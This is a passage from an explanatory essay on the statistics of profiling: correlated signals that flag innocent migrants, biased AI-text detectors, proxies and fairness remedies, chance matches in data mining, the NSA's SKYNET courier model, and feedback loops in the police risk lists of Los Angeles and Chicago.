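The designer mistakenly averaged the two groups' rates before raising the result to the fifth power. The correct method raises each group's rate to the fifth power and then averages, which gives far more weight to the group with the higher rate. Each signal is 8 times as common among innocent migrants as among other innocent people, so all five together are 8⁵, or 32,768, times as common.

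Checking the signals two at a time might not reveal much of the problem. Among innocent people, any two signals have a correlation of only 0.09 and occur together 2.3 times as often as they would if they were independent, but all five occur together 366 times as often. Even the formula for correlated signals would overestimate the precision, at about 23 per cent, because it does not allow for overlap that comes almost entirely from one small group.

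Counting the people with all five signals would expose the error, because the records contain about 520 and the designer expected nine. A model trained on past cases with known outcomes would also learn that only 1.5 per cent of these people are threats, and would give them all that score. The score is right on average, but it is 20 times too high for the migrants and far too low for the others.

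### Changing the assumptions

The result depends little on the assumption that migrants and others are equally likely to be threats. If migrants were ten times as likely to be threats, with the total number of threats still at 100, about 1 in 190 flagged migrants would be a threat. If all 100 threats were migrants, 1 in 67 flagged migrants would be a threat. A flagged migrant would be more likely than not to be a threat only if nearly 12 per cent of recent migrants, or about 5,800 people, were threats.

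The example also assumes that migrant threats have the same signals as other threats, although migration would presumably give them more. This too makes little difference, because even if all five migrant threats had every signal, only about 1 in 100 flagged migrants would be a threat.

Requiring fewer signals produces many more false alarms but spreads them more evenly.

| Signals required | Innocent people flagged | Migrants' share of them | Real threats flagged | Precision among migrants | Precision among others |
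|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 261,000 | 18% | 99 | 1 in 9,300 | 0.04% |
| 2 or more | 54,600 | 61% | 91 | 1 in 7,300 | 0.4% |
| 3 or more | 17,000 | 94% | 68 | 1 in 4,700 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 4,380 | 99% | 34 | 1 in 2,600 | 53% |
| All 5 | 512 | 99.9% | 8 | 1 in 1,300 | 96% |

Requiring more signals before raising an alarm protects most innocent people, but it protects migrants least, because each signal appears in 40 per cent of innocent migrants and only 5 per cent of other innocent people.

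Real threats may also learn which signals the system uses and avoid them. If each signal occurred in only 20 per cent of threats, the system would still flag 512 innocent people but would have only about a 3 per cent chance of catching one threat. Its precision would be 1 in 16,000, below the base rate of 1 in 10,000, so the police would do better to pick people at random.

The 96 per cent precision among non-migrants holds only if no group of them has its own common cause for the signals. If 10,000 of the 950,000 non-migrants work night shifts and show each signal as often as migrants do, they add about 102 false alarms, and precision among non-migrants falls to 7 per cent.

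The figure of 512 also depends on how common the signals are among innocent migrants and how often they occur together. If each signal occurred in 20 per cent of innocent migrants instead of 40, the system would flag only 16 of them, and its overall precision would be 32 per cent. If each signal still occurred in 40 per cent, but always in the same people, perhaps because they were the newest arrivals, the system would flag about 20,000.

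The exact percentages apply only to this example, but under all these changes migrants still make up a larger share of the false alarms than of the population. A designer who multiplies population-wide frequencies also underestimates the number of false alarms, as long as the system requires at least two signals.

### Seven detectors with the same mistake

Researchers have measured the effect of a shared cause in software that flags essays as AI-written, which schools use to catch cheating. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays, 91 for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. The detectors made few mistakes on the American essays but wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays on average. All seven agreed in flagging 18 of the TOEFL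 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about three at most.

Non-native writers tend to use a narrower range of words, which makes their text easier for a language model to predict, and many detectors treat predictable text as a sign of AI. A teacher who saw seven detectors agree would probably feel sure that the student had cheated, but all seven may be reacting to the same predictable wording. Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the wording. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false-positive rate fell to 12 per cent, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised their rate from 5 to 57 per cent.

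The samples were small, and some detectors are now much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two current detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely labelled college application essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells another detector, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

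Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Four detectors had false-positive rates below 1 per cent. Another four, which rely most directly on how predictable the words are, flagged nearly every manuscript as AI-written. Those four would almost always agree on such manuscripts, but their agreement would be no stronger evidence than a single detector's result.

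Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with the same text after a native speaker had edited it, so differences in topic or author can't explain the results. Editing cut one detector's false-positive rate from 17 to 8 per cent but raised another's from 25 to 32 per cent. Style therefore affects the verdicts, but making the English sound more native doesn't always reduce false positives.

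### Explaining the signals away

In a 1988 passage quoted in *Unifying Computing and Cognition*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the standard illustration of how a known cause should change a verdict. A neighbour phones you at work to say that your burglar alarm has gone off. You then hear that there has been an earthquake nearby. Earthquakes can also set off the alarm, so a burglary now seems less likely. This effect, in which finding a second explanation for a fact makes the first less credible, is called explaining away.

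Recent migration does the same for the five signals. A person with all five has a 1.5 per cent chance of being a threat if nobody knows whether he is a recent migrant. The chance is 0.08 per cent if he is known to be a migrant and 96 per cent if he is known not to be. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for a migrant (60/40) and 12 for anyone else (60/5), so all five together multiply the odds that he is a threat by about 7.6 for a migrant and 249,000 for anyone else.

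A second cause doesn't always explain the evidence away. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) works out when it does. With S for "has all five signals", T for "is a real threat" and M for "is a recent migrant", the condition is

P(S | T, M) × P(S | not T, not M) < P(S | T, not M) × P(S | not T, M)

In the migrant example the right-hand side is 32,768 times the left, so the condition holds easily. It fails when the two causes work mainly in combination. A fire needs both flammable material and something to ignite it, so someone who smells smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect a source of ignition. Similarly, if a signal arose mainly in people who were both migrants and threats, learning that someone was a migrant would justify more suspicion.

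Taking migration into account does not lower every migrant's score. Among people with none of the five signals, a migrant has about a 1 in 76,000 chance of being a threat, compared with 1 in 756,000 for a non-migrant. Both chances are tiny, but lacking the signals is stronger evidence of innocence for a non-migrant.

Knowing who has recently migrated protects migrants only if the system uses separate likelihood ratios for the five signals, one set for migrants and one for everyone else. If the designer instead adds recent migration to naive Bayes as a sixth signal, nobody's score changes, because migrants make up 5 per cent of both threats and innocent people and the likelihood ratio is therefore 1. If migrants were somewhat more likely to be threats, the sixth signal would raise every migrant's score and still not explain away the other five.

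### Leaving the group out

Most designers avoid the issue by leaving out group membership, which is called "fairness through unawareness". *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use any protected attribute, such as race. The system in the migrant example passes the equivalent test because it has no field for migration, yet more than 99.9 per cent of the people it wrongly flags are migrants.

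The approach fails because other records, known as proxies, carry much the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a combination of features can reveal membership as well as a single one can. In the example, 30 per cent of the people with any one signal are migrants, but 98.5 per cent of those with all five are. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) found that education, age and distance from the parents' home acted as proxies for a non-European background in a real fraud score for student grants.

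A designer could also remove the proxies, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression. In the migrant example, that would remove all five signals and leave nothing to score. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes the definition of a proxy as far from obvious, and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that nearly every variable in common use correlates at least partly with some protected group. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) expect the problem to grow as AI improves and has more data to draw on.

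Economists have proposed subtler remedies. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, include group membership when fitting the model, so that the other variables don't absorb its effect, and then score everyone as if they belonged to the same average group. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, tested a version of this on New York City's system for deciding whom to detain before trial, along with a model fitted only to white defendants and then applied to everyone. Both led to substantially fewer detentions of Black defendants than the commonly used algorithms.

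These remedies deal with variables that get extra weight because they stand in for race. They don't help when the same signals mean different things in different groups, because they give two people with identical records the same score. No such rule can work in the migrant example, where a migrant with all five signals has a 1 in 1,300 chance of being a threat and a non-migrant with the same five has a 96 per cent chance. Fitting the model only to non-migrants would be worse than doing nothing, because it would give each signal a likelihood ratio of 12 and score all 512 innocent migrants at 96 per cent.

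### Whether to tell the system

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for using group membership, citing data on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The version they studied ignored gender. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. A woman who scored 7 was about as risky as a man who scored 5, so a judge who applied the same cutoff to everyone would detain women who were safer than some of the men released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted in 2016 that this makes the scores more accurate.

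The same can happen in hiring. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes a hypothetical employer who looks for people involved in economics and finance. In one group, the people involved in those fields are the less talented ones, so an employer who ignores group membership picks the wrong candidates from that group.

Governments have repeatedly used group data to raise suspicion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched university, residence and immigration records for terrorist "sleepers". According to the German Federal Constitutional Court (2006), they looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and were born in particular countries. About 32,000 men fitted the profile, according to the anti-discrimination group BUG, and the search found no sleepers. The court ruled that police may run such searches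 only when there is a specific danger, not just a general threat of terrorism.

Benefit agencies have done much the same. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authority treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor in childcare benefit claims. A Danish model for detecting claimants who have secretly moved abroad also uses nationality, according to Fortune (2024). Neither agency is known to have used nationality to explain away innocent signals. *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, by Amnesty staff members Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva, includes Amnesty's demand for a ban on using nationality, ethnicity "or proxies thereof" to score people for possible crime or fraud.

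Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory, that technical fixes can't cure this, and that states should prohibit it in law enforcement, migration and social security. The migrant example supports part of the argument, because no adjustment to a score that ignores migration would solve the problem, but it doesn't show that every profile must discriminate. If a signal were equally common among innocent people in every group, its false alarms would fall on each group roughly in proportion to the group's size. Such signals may be scarce, though, since Yang and Dobbie found that nearly every input to criminal-justice algorithms is correlated with race.

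The law mostly favours leaving group data out. Holstege and colleagues explain that the EU's data protection regulation restricts the collection of data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act may allow an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but lawyers are unsure how the two laws fit together. In the United States, Yang and Dobbie report that all commonly used criminal-justice algorithms exclude race.

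Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that American designers overestimate the legal barrier. On her reading, an algorithm may not set a different threshold for each race, but it may use race to decide which other traits are relevant to a person's risk. This is close to what would protect migrants in the example, where only the weight of the signals changes and the threshold stays the same. It would also rule out adding points for belonging to a group. Hellman accepts that some uses of protected traits are probably illegal, and a designer who relied on her argument would take a legal risk.

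A more cautious option is to use group data only to check the system's errors. If an agency doesn't have this data, *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) proposes estimating people's groups from other information and using the estimates to find and correct errors. However, *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a score can be fair to the estimated groups and still unfair to the real ones. A check might well reveal that nearly all the people falsely flagged are migrants. But if the agency still couldn't use migration in the score, it would have to flag either everyone with the five signals or no one. Flagging no one would spare 512 innocent people but miss about 8 of the 100 threats.

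## Searching large databases for suspicious combinations

Innocent people can also show a suspicious combination by chance, even when the signals have no common cause. With m yes-or-no signals there are 2^m possible combinations, about a million for 20 signals and more than a billion for 30. An analyst who searches enough of them will find some that fit the few known threats and hardly anyone else, even if none of the signals is related to being a threat.

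### Two nights in the same hotel

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government planned a programme, Total Information Awareness, to search hotel records, travel data and credit-card receipts for signs of terrorism. Congress stopped funding it in 2003. *Mining of Massive Datasets*, by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, uses a search of this kind to show how many matches can occur by chance.

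Suppose plotters meet in hotels, so the police look for pairs of people who were at the same hotel on two different days. The population is a billion, and each person spends one day in 100 at a hotel. There are 100,000 hotels, and the police have records for 1,000 days. Suppose also that there are no plotters at all, and that everyone picks days and hotels at random. The number of suspicious pairs follows from five steps:

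- Two particular people are both at a hotel on a particular day: 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴
- They are at the same hotel that day: 10⁻⁴ / 100,000 = 10⁻⁹
- They are at the same hotel on each of two particular days: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸
- Pairs of people: about (10⁹)² / 2 = 5 × 10¹⁷
- Pairs of days: about 1,000² / 2 = 5 × 10⁵

The expected number of matches is therefore

5 × 10¹⁷ × 5 × 10⁵ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 250,000

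The coincidence has a one in a billion billion chance of occurring for any particular pair of people and pair of days, yet the police would find it a quarter of a million times. If ten pairs of real plotters were also in the data, about one match in 25,000 would be real, and the police would have to investigate half a million innocent people to find them.

Leskovec and colleagues call this lesson Bonferroni's principle, after a statistical correction for searching many possibilities at once. The principle is to calculate, before searching, how many matches random data would produce. If that number is much larger than the number of real cases, almost every match will be false.

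The number of chance matches depends heavily on how narrow the search is. If the police required three shared days instead of two, the expected number would fall from 250,000 to about 0.08. In an exercise from the textbook, 100 million shoppers each visit a supermarket 100 times a year and buy 10 of its 1,000 items each time. If they choose at random, the expected number of identical baskets is about 0.0002, so a match would almost certainly not be due to chance.

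Two people buying the same items would not be good evidence of terrorism either, because shoppers don't choose at random. They might be following the same recipe, and two colleagues might stay at the same hotel for a conference every year. Bonferroni's principle accounts only for matches due to chance, but common causes like these produce more. A search that fails the principle's test is hopeless, and one that passes may still produce mostly false alarms.

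### Fitting a rule to seven people

In the hotel example, the police choose the suspicious pattern in advance, but software that learns from past cases selects one from a vast number of candidates, so it is much more likely to find a pattern that fits those cases by chance. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training cases that new cases don't share. The risk is greatest when there are very few known threats.

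Suppose an agency knows of seven couriers who carry messages for terrorists, and has 80 yes-or-no facts about everyone in the country. Each fact is true of half the population, and the facts are unrelated to one another and to being a courier. The agency considers every rule that specifies ten of the facts, such as "has the first, lacks the second" and so on. Each rule matches one person in 1,024. The expected number of rules that match at least four of the seven couriers is about

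C(80, 10) × 2¹⁰ × 35 × (1/1,024)⁴ ≈ 53,500

C(80, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten facts from 80, and 35 is the number of ways to choose four couriers from seven. Each of these 53,500 rules would catch one in 1,024 of the couriers the agency doesn't yet know about, which is no better than picking people at random, although it seems to catch more than half of all couriers with a false-positive rate of only 0.1 per cent.

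Testing a rule on the same seven couriers would hide the problem, because the agency chose the rule because it fit them. The standard remedy is to fit the rule to some of the cases and test whether it catches the rest. More cases also help a great deal. With 14 known couriers, the expected number of rules that match at least eight of them by luck is about 0.000004. But real software can choose among rules far more complicated than these, and 14 couriers who all travel the same route provide much less information than 14 unrelated ones.

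### SKYNET

*SKYNET* (2012), a set of top-secret slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders in Pakistan. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept published them in 2015. The analysts started with seven phones of known couriers and tried to learn a rule from them. They then scanned about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

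The software used metadata, which records a phone's location and the time and recipient of its calls, but not what people say. It calculated 80 features for each phone and ignored whether the phone had any contact with a known suspect. A second presentation, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists signals of interest to the programme, including trips between Peshawar and Lahore, overnight stays, airport visits, frequent changes of SIM card, and phones that only receive calls.

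The NSA tested several methods on the couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen phones, whose users it assumed were innocent. It set each method's threshold to catch half the couriers. The table converts the false-positive rates into numbers of phones.

| Method | False-positive rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest (a type of tree ensemble) | 0.18% | 99,000 |
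| Random forest with extra training cases | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Nobody can calculate the precision, because nobody knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100 among the 55 million phones, the best method would flag 50 of them and 4,400 others, a precision of about 1 per cent. The plain random forest would have a precision of 0.05 per cent.

In 2016, Ars Technica UK published a critical analysis of the slides. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* summarises it and quotes Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball objected that the NSA had very few known terrorists to learn from, and that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on its training records. The NSA avoided the simplest form of that mistake by holding out each courier in turn, training the model on the other six, and checking whether it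 could find the seventh.

Ball's objection to the number of cases is harder to answer. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate. If a detector catches four couriers out of seven, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 18 to 90 per cent. That interval assumes the seven are a random sample of couriers, but they all worked for the same leadership, so the test may show only that the model can recognise members of one network.

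The figure of 0.008 per cent, or eight false alarms in the 100,000 test phones, is even more doubtful. To get it, the analysts trained the model on additional phones that were mentioned in intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and had "interesting" travel patterns. The model therefore learned partly from the analysts' idea of how a courier travels. The slides also don't show that the seven test phones were absent from those reports. If any were present, the model could have been tested on a phone already used to train it.

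The NSA had some evidence that the ranking worked on the full 55 million phones. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. But being under surveillance doesn't mean someone is a courier. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency as well as alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

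The slides highlighted Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His phone scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, though not necessarily highest overall. The NSA labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan denies belonging to either group, and the slides contain no evidence for the label. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once, and a reporter who covers al-Qaeda and the Taliban has good reason to travel and use a phone much as a courier does. Letters from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda saw him as a journalist. In one, bin Laden told his deputies not to get involved in the details of a documentary Zaidan was planning.

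Zaidan was probably a suspect before SKYNET gave him a high score. The Intercept pointed out that he already had a number in the US government's terrorism database. An analyst could easily have taken the score and the database entry as confirming each other, but that would count the same evidence twice if both resulted from Zaidan's journalism.

Little is known about how the NSA used the results, and the agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions. The second presentation includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates travel reports, so analysts were apparently meant to review the output. American drone strikes relied partly on phone metadata, but neither presentation connects SKYNET to a strike. Zaidan later sued the US government, claiming that it had put him on a list of people to kill. Courthouse News reports that the judge agreed with the government that he had not alleged a link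 between SKYNET and that list. The figure of 99,000 is an estimate of how many innocent phones one version would flag at one threshold, not a count of people who were watched, arrested or attacked.

### Starting from a pattern or from a suspect

Jonas and Harper argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), six years before the NSA made its slides, that searches of this kind would fail. Jonas was a scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They pointed out that companies model card fraud using many thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and each is planned differently. Flagging anyone whose behaviour is unusual would also be unreliable, because nearly everyone is unusual in some way and terrorists can take care to act normally.

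Their main example is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, made in the days after 11 September. Asher searched for people in the United States with characteristics that he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including their ethnicity and religion. His list of 1,200 people included five of the 19 hijackers. One hit in 240 is far better than chance, but the hijackers were already known, so Asher was in effect testing his criteria on the same cases that had informed them. Even so, more than 99 per cent of the people on the list had not taken part in the attack.

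Jonas and Harper recommended starting from known suspects and following their connections, which they called subject-based analysis. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA already knew that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had links to al-Qaeda. Al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book. The hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers, a credit card and a frequent-flyer number, so investigators who found these two could have traced some of the others.

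In the hotel example, suppose the police already know one plotter and look for anyone who was at the same hotel as him on two days. They compare him with a billion people instead of comparing 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so the expected number of chance matches falls from 250,000 to 0.0005. The same coincidence is almost worthless in an open search but strong evidence when it involves a known plotter. Links to a suspect can still have innocent explanations. His relatives and colleagues may share his hotels, and a search of bin Laden's contacts would turn up Zaidan.

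The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a similar but less sweeping conclusion. Its committee judged that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor a desirable goal for research, because an unusual pattern is more likely to have an innocent explanation than a terrorist one. But it thought analysts could usefully search for specific patterns seen in earlier plots, or for the steps an attack on a particular target would require. Even if such searches only forced terrorists to abandon methods that had worked before, that would put them at a disadvantage. The committee also said that nobody should be arrested, searched or denied rights solely because of a data-mining result.

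In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) replied to Jonas and Harper before the US Senate. He argued that agencies don't need many past attacks to learn from, because they can model the more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons. They could then combine the models and screen in stages, following links from confirmed suspects to find some of the people earlier stages missed.

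This is a reasonable answer to the shortage of cases. But a good model of identity theft finds identity thieves, few of whom are terrorists. Combining several models also brings back the problem of correlated signals. Taipale cited early research in which staged screening greatly reduced false alarms and missed almost nobody, but he acknowledged that the method still needed testing in real systems.

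He also thought the division between patterns and suspects was too sharp. Sharing a frequent-flyer number may mean nothing, but sharing one with a known terrorist is worth investigating, and finding such cases may require screening all shared numbers. That is true, but most of the evidence in his example comes from the link to a known terrorist. SKYNET's courier model had no such starting point, because the NSA had chosen not to use links to known phones.

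### Why card fraud is easier

Pattern search works much better against payment-card fraud. The National Research Council noted that private companies usually have plentiful, well-organised data and can often find out whether a flag was right. If a bank adopts a pattern that matched past fraud only by chance, it will therefore discover the mistake quickly, when the customers it contacts confirm that they made the purchases. It can then retrain the model on the corrected cases.

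An intelligence agency rarely learns for certain whether a suspect is innocent. If it watches a phone for a year and finds nothing, the owner may be innocent or may be a careful courier. The agency can't ask him without revealing that it is watching, and it couldn't rely on his denial.

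## Police risk lists built from police records

Police forces have many more past violent crimes to learn from than the NSA had known couriers. But much of a police database records where officers went and whom they stopped. A force that uses such records to decide whom to watch may treat its own earlier decisions as evidence.

Suppose a man's threat score includes a point for every recorded contact with the police. Officers stop him and write a report, which raises his score and puts him on a list. Officers then look out for him and stop him again. His score can keep rising even if his behaviour never changes, while a man who behaves the same way but has never been stopped stays at zero. The effects of this feedback loop depend on how much of the evidence comes from the police themselves.

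### Drawing balls from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out where such a loop leads. Their model concerns neighbourhoods, but the logic is the same for people. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and can visit only one of them each day. An urn holds the crime records, with a red ball for each crime in A and a black ball for each crime in B. Every day has three steps:

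1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and visits the area of that colour.
2. He either finds a crime there or doesn't.
3. If he finds one, he adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

He learns nothing that day about the area he didn't visit. Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The table shows a run in which the first three recorded crimes all come from A.

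| Crimes recorded so far | Red balls | Black balls | Chance that the next visit is to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One, in A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Two, both in A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Three, all in A | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Runs like this are common. The first three recorded crimes all come from the same area half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the officer tossed a coin to choose. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on chance. From this starting point every share is equally likely, so there is a 20 per cent chance that one of two identical areas ends up with more than 90 per cent of the visits. If the urn starts with three red balls and one black, perhaps because police used to patrol A more heavily, A ends up with most of the visits seven times out of eight.

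If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every visit in the model. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in one area and 11 per cent in the other. Visits in proportion to crime would give the second area 52 per cent of the total, but in the model it eventually gets 100 per cent.

This long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear, however. If each area starts with 100 records, the first area's records would have to grow by a factor of more than three billion before the second area received 90 per cent of the visits. The process is much faster if the gap in crime is wider and old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated drug use about 30 per cent higher in one than in the other, and gave each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day.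 Within 1,000 days the model was sending police only to the area with more drug use, which should have received 57 per cent of the visits.

Drug use is close to a worst case, because police discover most drug offences themselves. Victims often report thefts and burglaries regardless of where police patrol. If residents' reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in the paper gives the 11 per cent area about 54 per cent of the visits, close to the correct 52. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports weaken the feedback without removing it, but little remains in this example. The result would be worse if people in one area were less willing to call the police.

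Their remedy is to leave some of the crimes that officers discover out of the program's data. If police spend 90 per cent of their days in A and the rest in B, the data omits 90 per cent of the crimes they find in A and 10 per cent of those in B. In simulations, this brought the predictions of PredPol, a commercial program that tells police where to patrol, close to each area's true share of crime. A list of people would need a similar correction for how much police attention each person was already getting, so the force would have to record why officers made each stop.

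### LASER in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department ran such a list under its LASER programme (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) from 2011 until it suspended the programme in August 2018. The designers compared the programme to a surgeon removing tumours with a laser. The fullest account is the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General.

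Analysts chose people to score by reading arrest reports and the cards officers fill in after stopping someone. The 12 highest scorers in each police area were labeled "chronic offenders".

| Signal | Points from 2011 | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on record | 5 for each arrest in the past two years |
| Guns | 5 for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident in the past two years |
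| "Quality police contact" in the past two years | 1 each | 1 each |

Under the 2011 rules, a single robbery with a handgun could be counted three times, for a total of 15 points: 5 for the violence, 5 for the gun and 5 for the probation that followed. Staff said a "quality" contact was one where the officer's notes mentioned a gun, but no document defined the term. The instructions also didn't explain how to decide whether someone was a gang member, or what to do about arrests that never led to a conviction.

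Every area had to list at least 12 people, so the score needed to get on the list depended on who else lived there. A quiet area would list its 12 highest scorers even if none of them was especially dangerous.

Officers received a bulletin with each listed person's photograph, address, cars and recent police contacts. The approved wording said that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone could not justify a stop. One area's bulletins instead told officers to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

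Many people reached the list by another route. Of the eight areas that the Inspector General visited, five accepted informal suggestions from officers in the field. Three said they still calculated points for these people to enter them in the database, and two areas didn't use the points at all. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had a score of zero, and the highest score was 101. When an officer nominates someone and an analyst then adds up the points, some of those points may come from stops that the same officer made, so the total may look like independent support for the officer's suspicion when it isn't.

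The database broke down the points for only 255 people. Of these, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrests. These figures may understate some people's arrest histories, because the 2017 rules counted only the past two years. Even so, three of the eight areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crime, although the programme was meant for violent repeat offenders.

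The rules made a feedback loop possible, but the review doesn't show how strong it was. Several people had between 20 and 45 recorded contacts, and some may have given police good reason for them. Nearly 30 per cent of the people in the database had no follow-up entries. When officers tried to contact someone, including for parole or probation checks, they failed to find the person about 70 per cent of the time. For about half of all entries, the Inspector General couldn't tell whether the programme had prompted the action.

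### A list that matches the arrest figures

Of the 233 people on the active list, 84 per cent were Latino or African American. The Inspector General compared the list with the department's 82,808 arrests for murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault from 2012 to 2018.

| | Active list | Arrests for violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| African American | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |
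| Other | 1% | 5% |

The similarity between the two columns doesn't settle whether the list was fair, because both come from the same police force. Suppose two groups are equally large and equally violent, but police solve twice as many of the first group's crimes. The first group would then make up two-thirds of arrests and two-thirds of any list built from them. The columns would match exactly, even though the groups are equally violent.

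The comparison doesn't show that the list was unfair either. Police usually learn of a murder or robbery from a victim or witness, so arrests for these crimes probably depend less on where officers patrol than drug arrests do. A better test would compare the groups' false-positive rates, but nobody can calculate those from the database. It also didn't record race, so the Inspector General had to look that up.

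Police Chief Michel Moore ended the programme in 2019, according to Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit*. Officers would focus instead on descriptions of suspects in reported crimes and on people recently released from custody. The department had earlier proposed keeping a list but dropping gang membership, police contacts and the quota of 12 from the rules. Dropping police contacts would have removed the most direct source of feedback, but arrests would still have counted.

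### Chicago's list of likely victims

Chicago's Strategic Subject List used a statistical model instead of a point sheet. The first version, in 2013, estimated who was likely to be murdered. Its only two inputs were a person's first-degree and second-degree links to murder victims. If police had arrested two people together and one was later killed, the other had a first-degree link to the victim. A second-degree link ran through one more person. The model counted both kinds of link over five years and gave more weight to recent ones.

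Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this version for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The police put 426 people on the list and told district commanders to act on it, but gave them little guidance on how. Most commanders told officers to make contact with the people listed. Over the next year the city had 405 murders, and three of the victims were on the list. Another 85 victims had no criminal record, so no list built from arrests could have included them.

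Being listed didn't make people any less likely to be shot or killed. The city's murder rate was already falling before the list was introduced, and the list didn't speed up the fall. People on the list were 39 per cent more likely than similar unlisted people to have a recorded contact with the police, although officers may only have been filling in more cards about them.

People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, an estimate based on only nine arrests. Extra contact with the police did not explain the extra arrests. Chicago police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked for suspects on the list, although the model had selected the people on it as possible victims. Saunders and colleagues thought this practice may have helped officers catch more gunmen, but officers who start with a list are also more likely to find evidence against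 the people on it than against anyone else.

By the fifth version, the score covered both victims and perpetrators of shootings, and its inputs included arrests for violence, guns and drugs. An arrest prompted by the list could therefore raise a person's score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the model counted every arrest as if the person were guilty, even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted them. But the police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so no new arrest could change anyone's score during that period.

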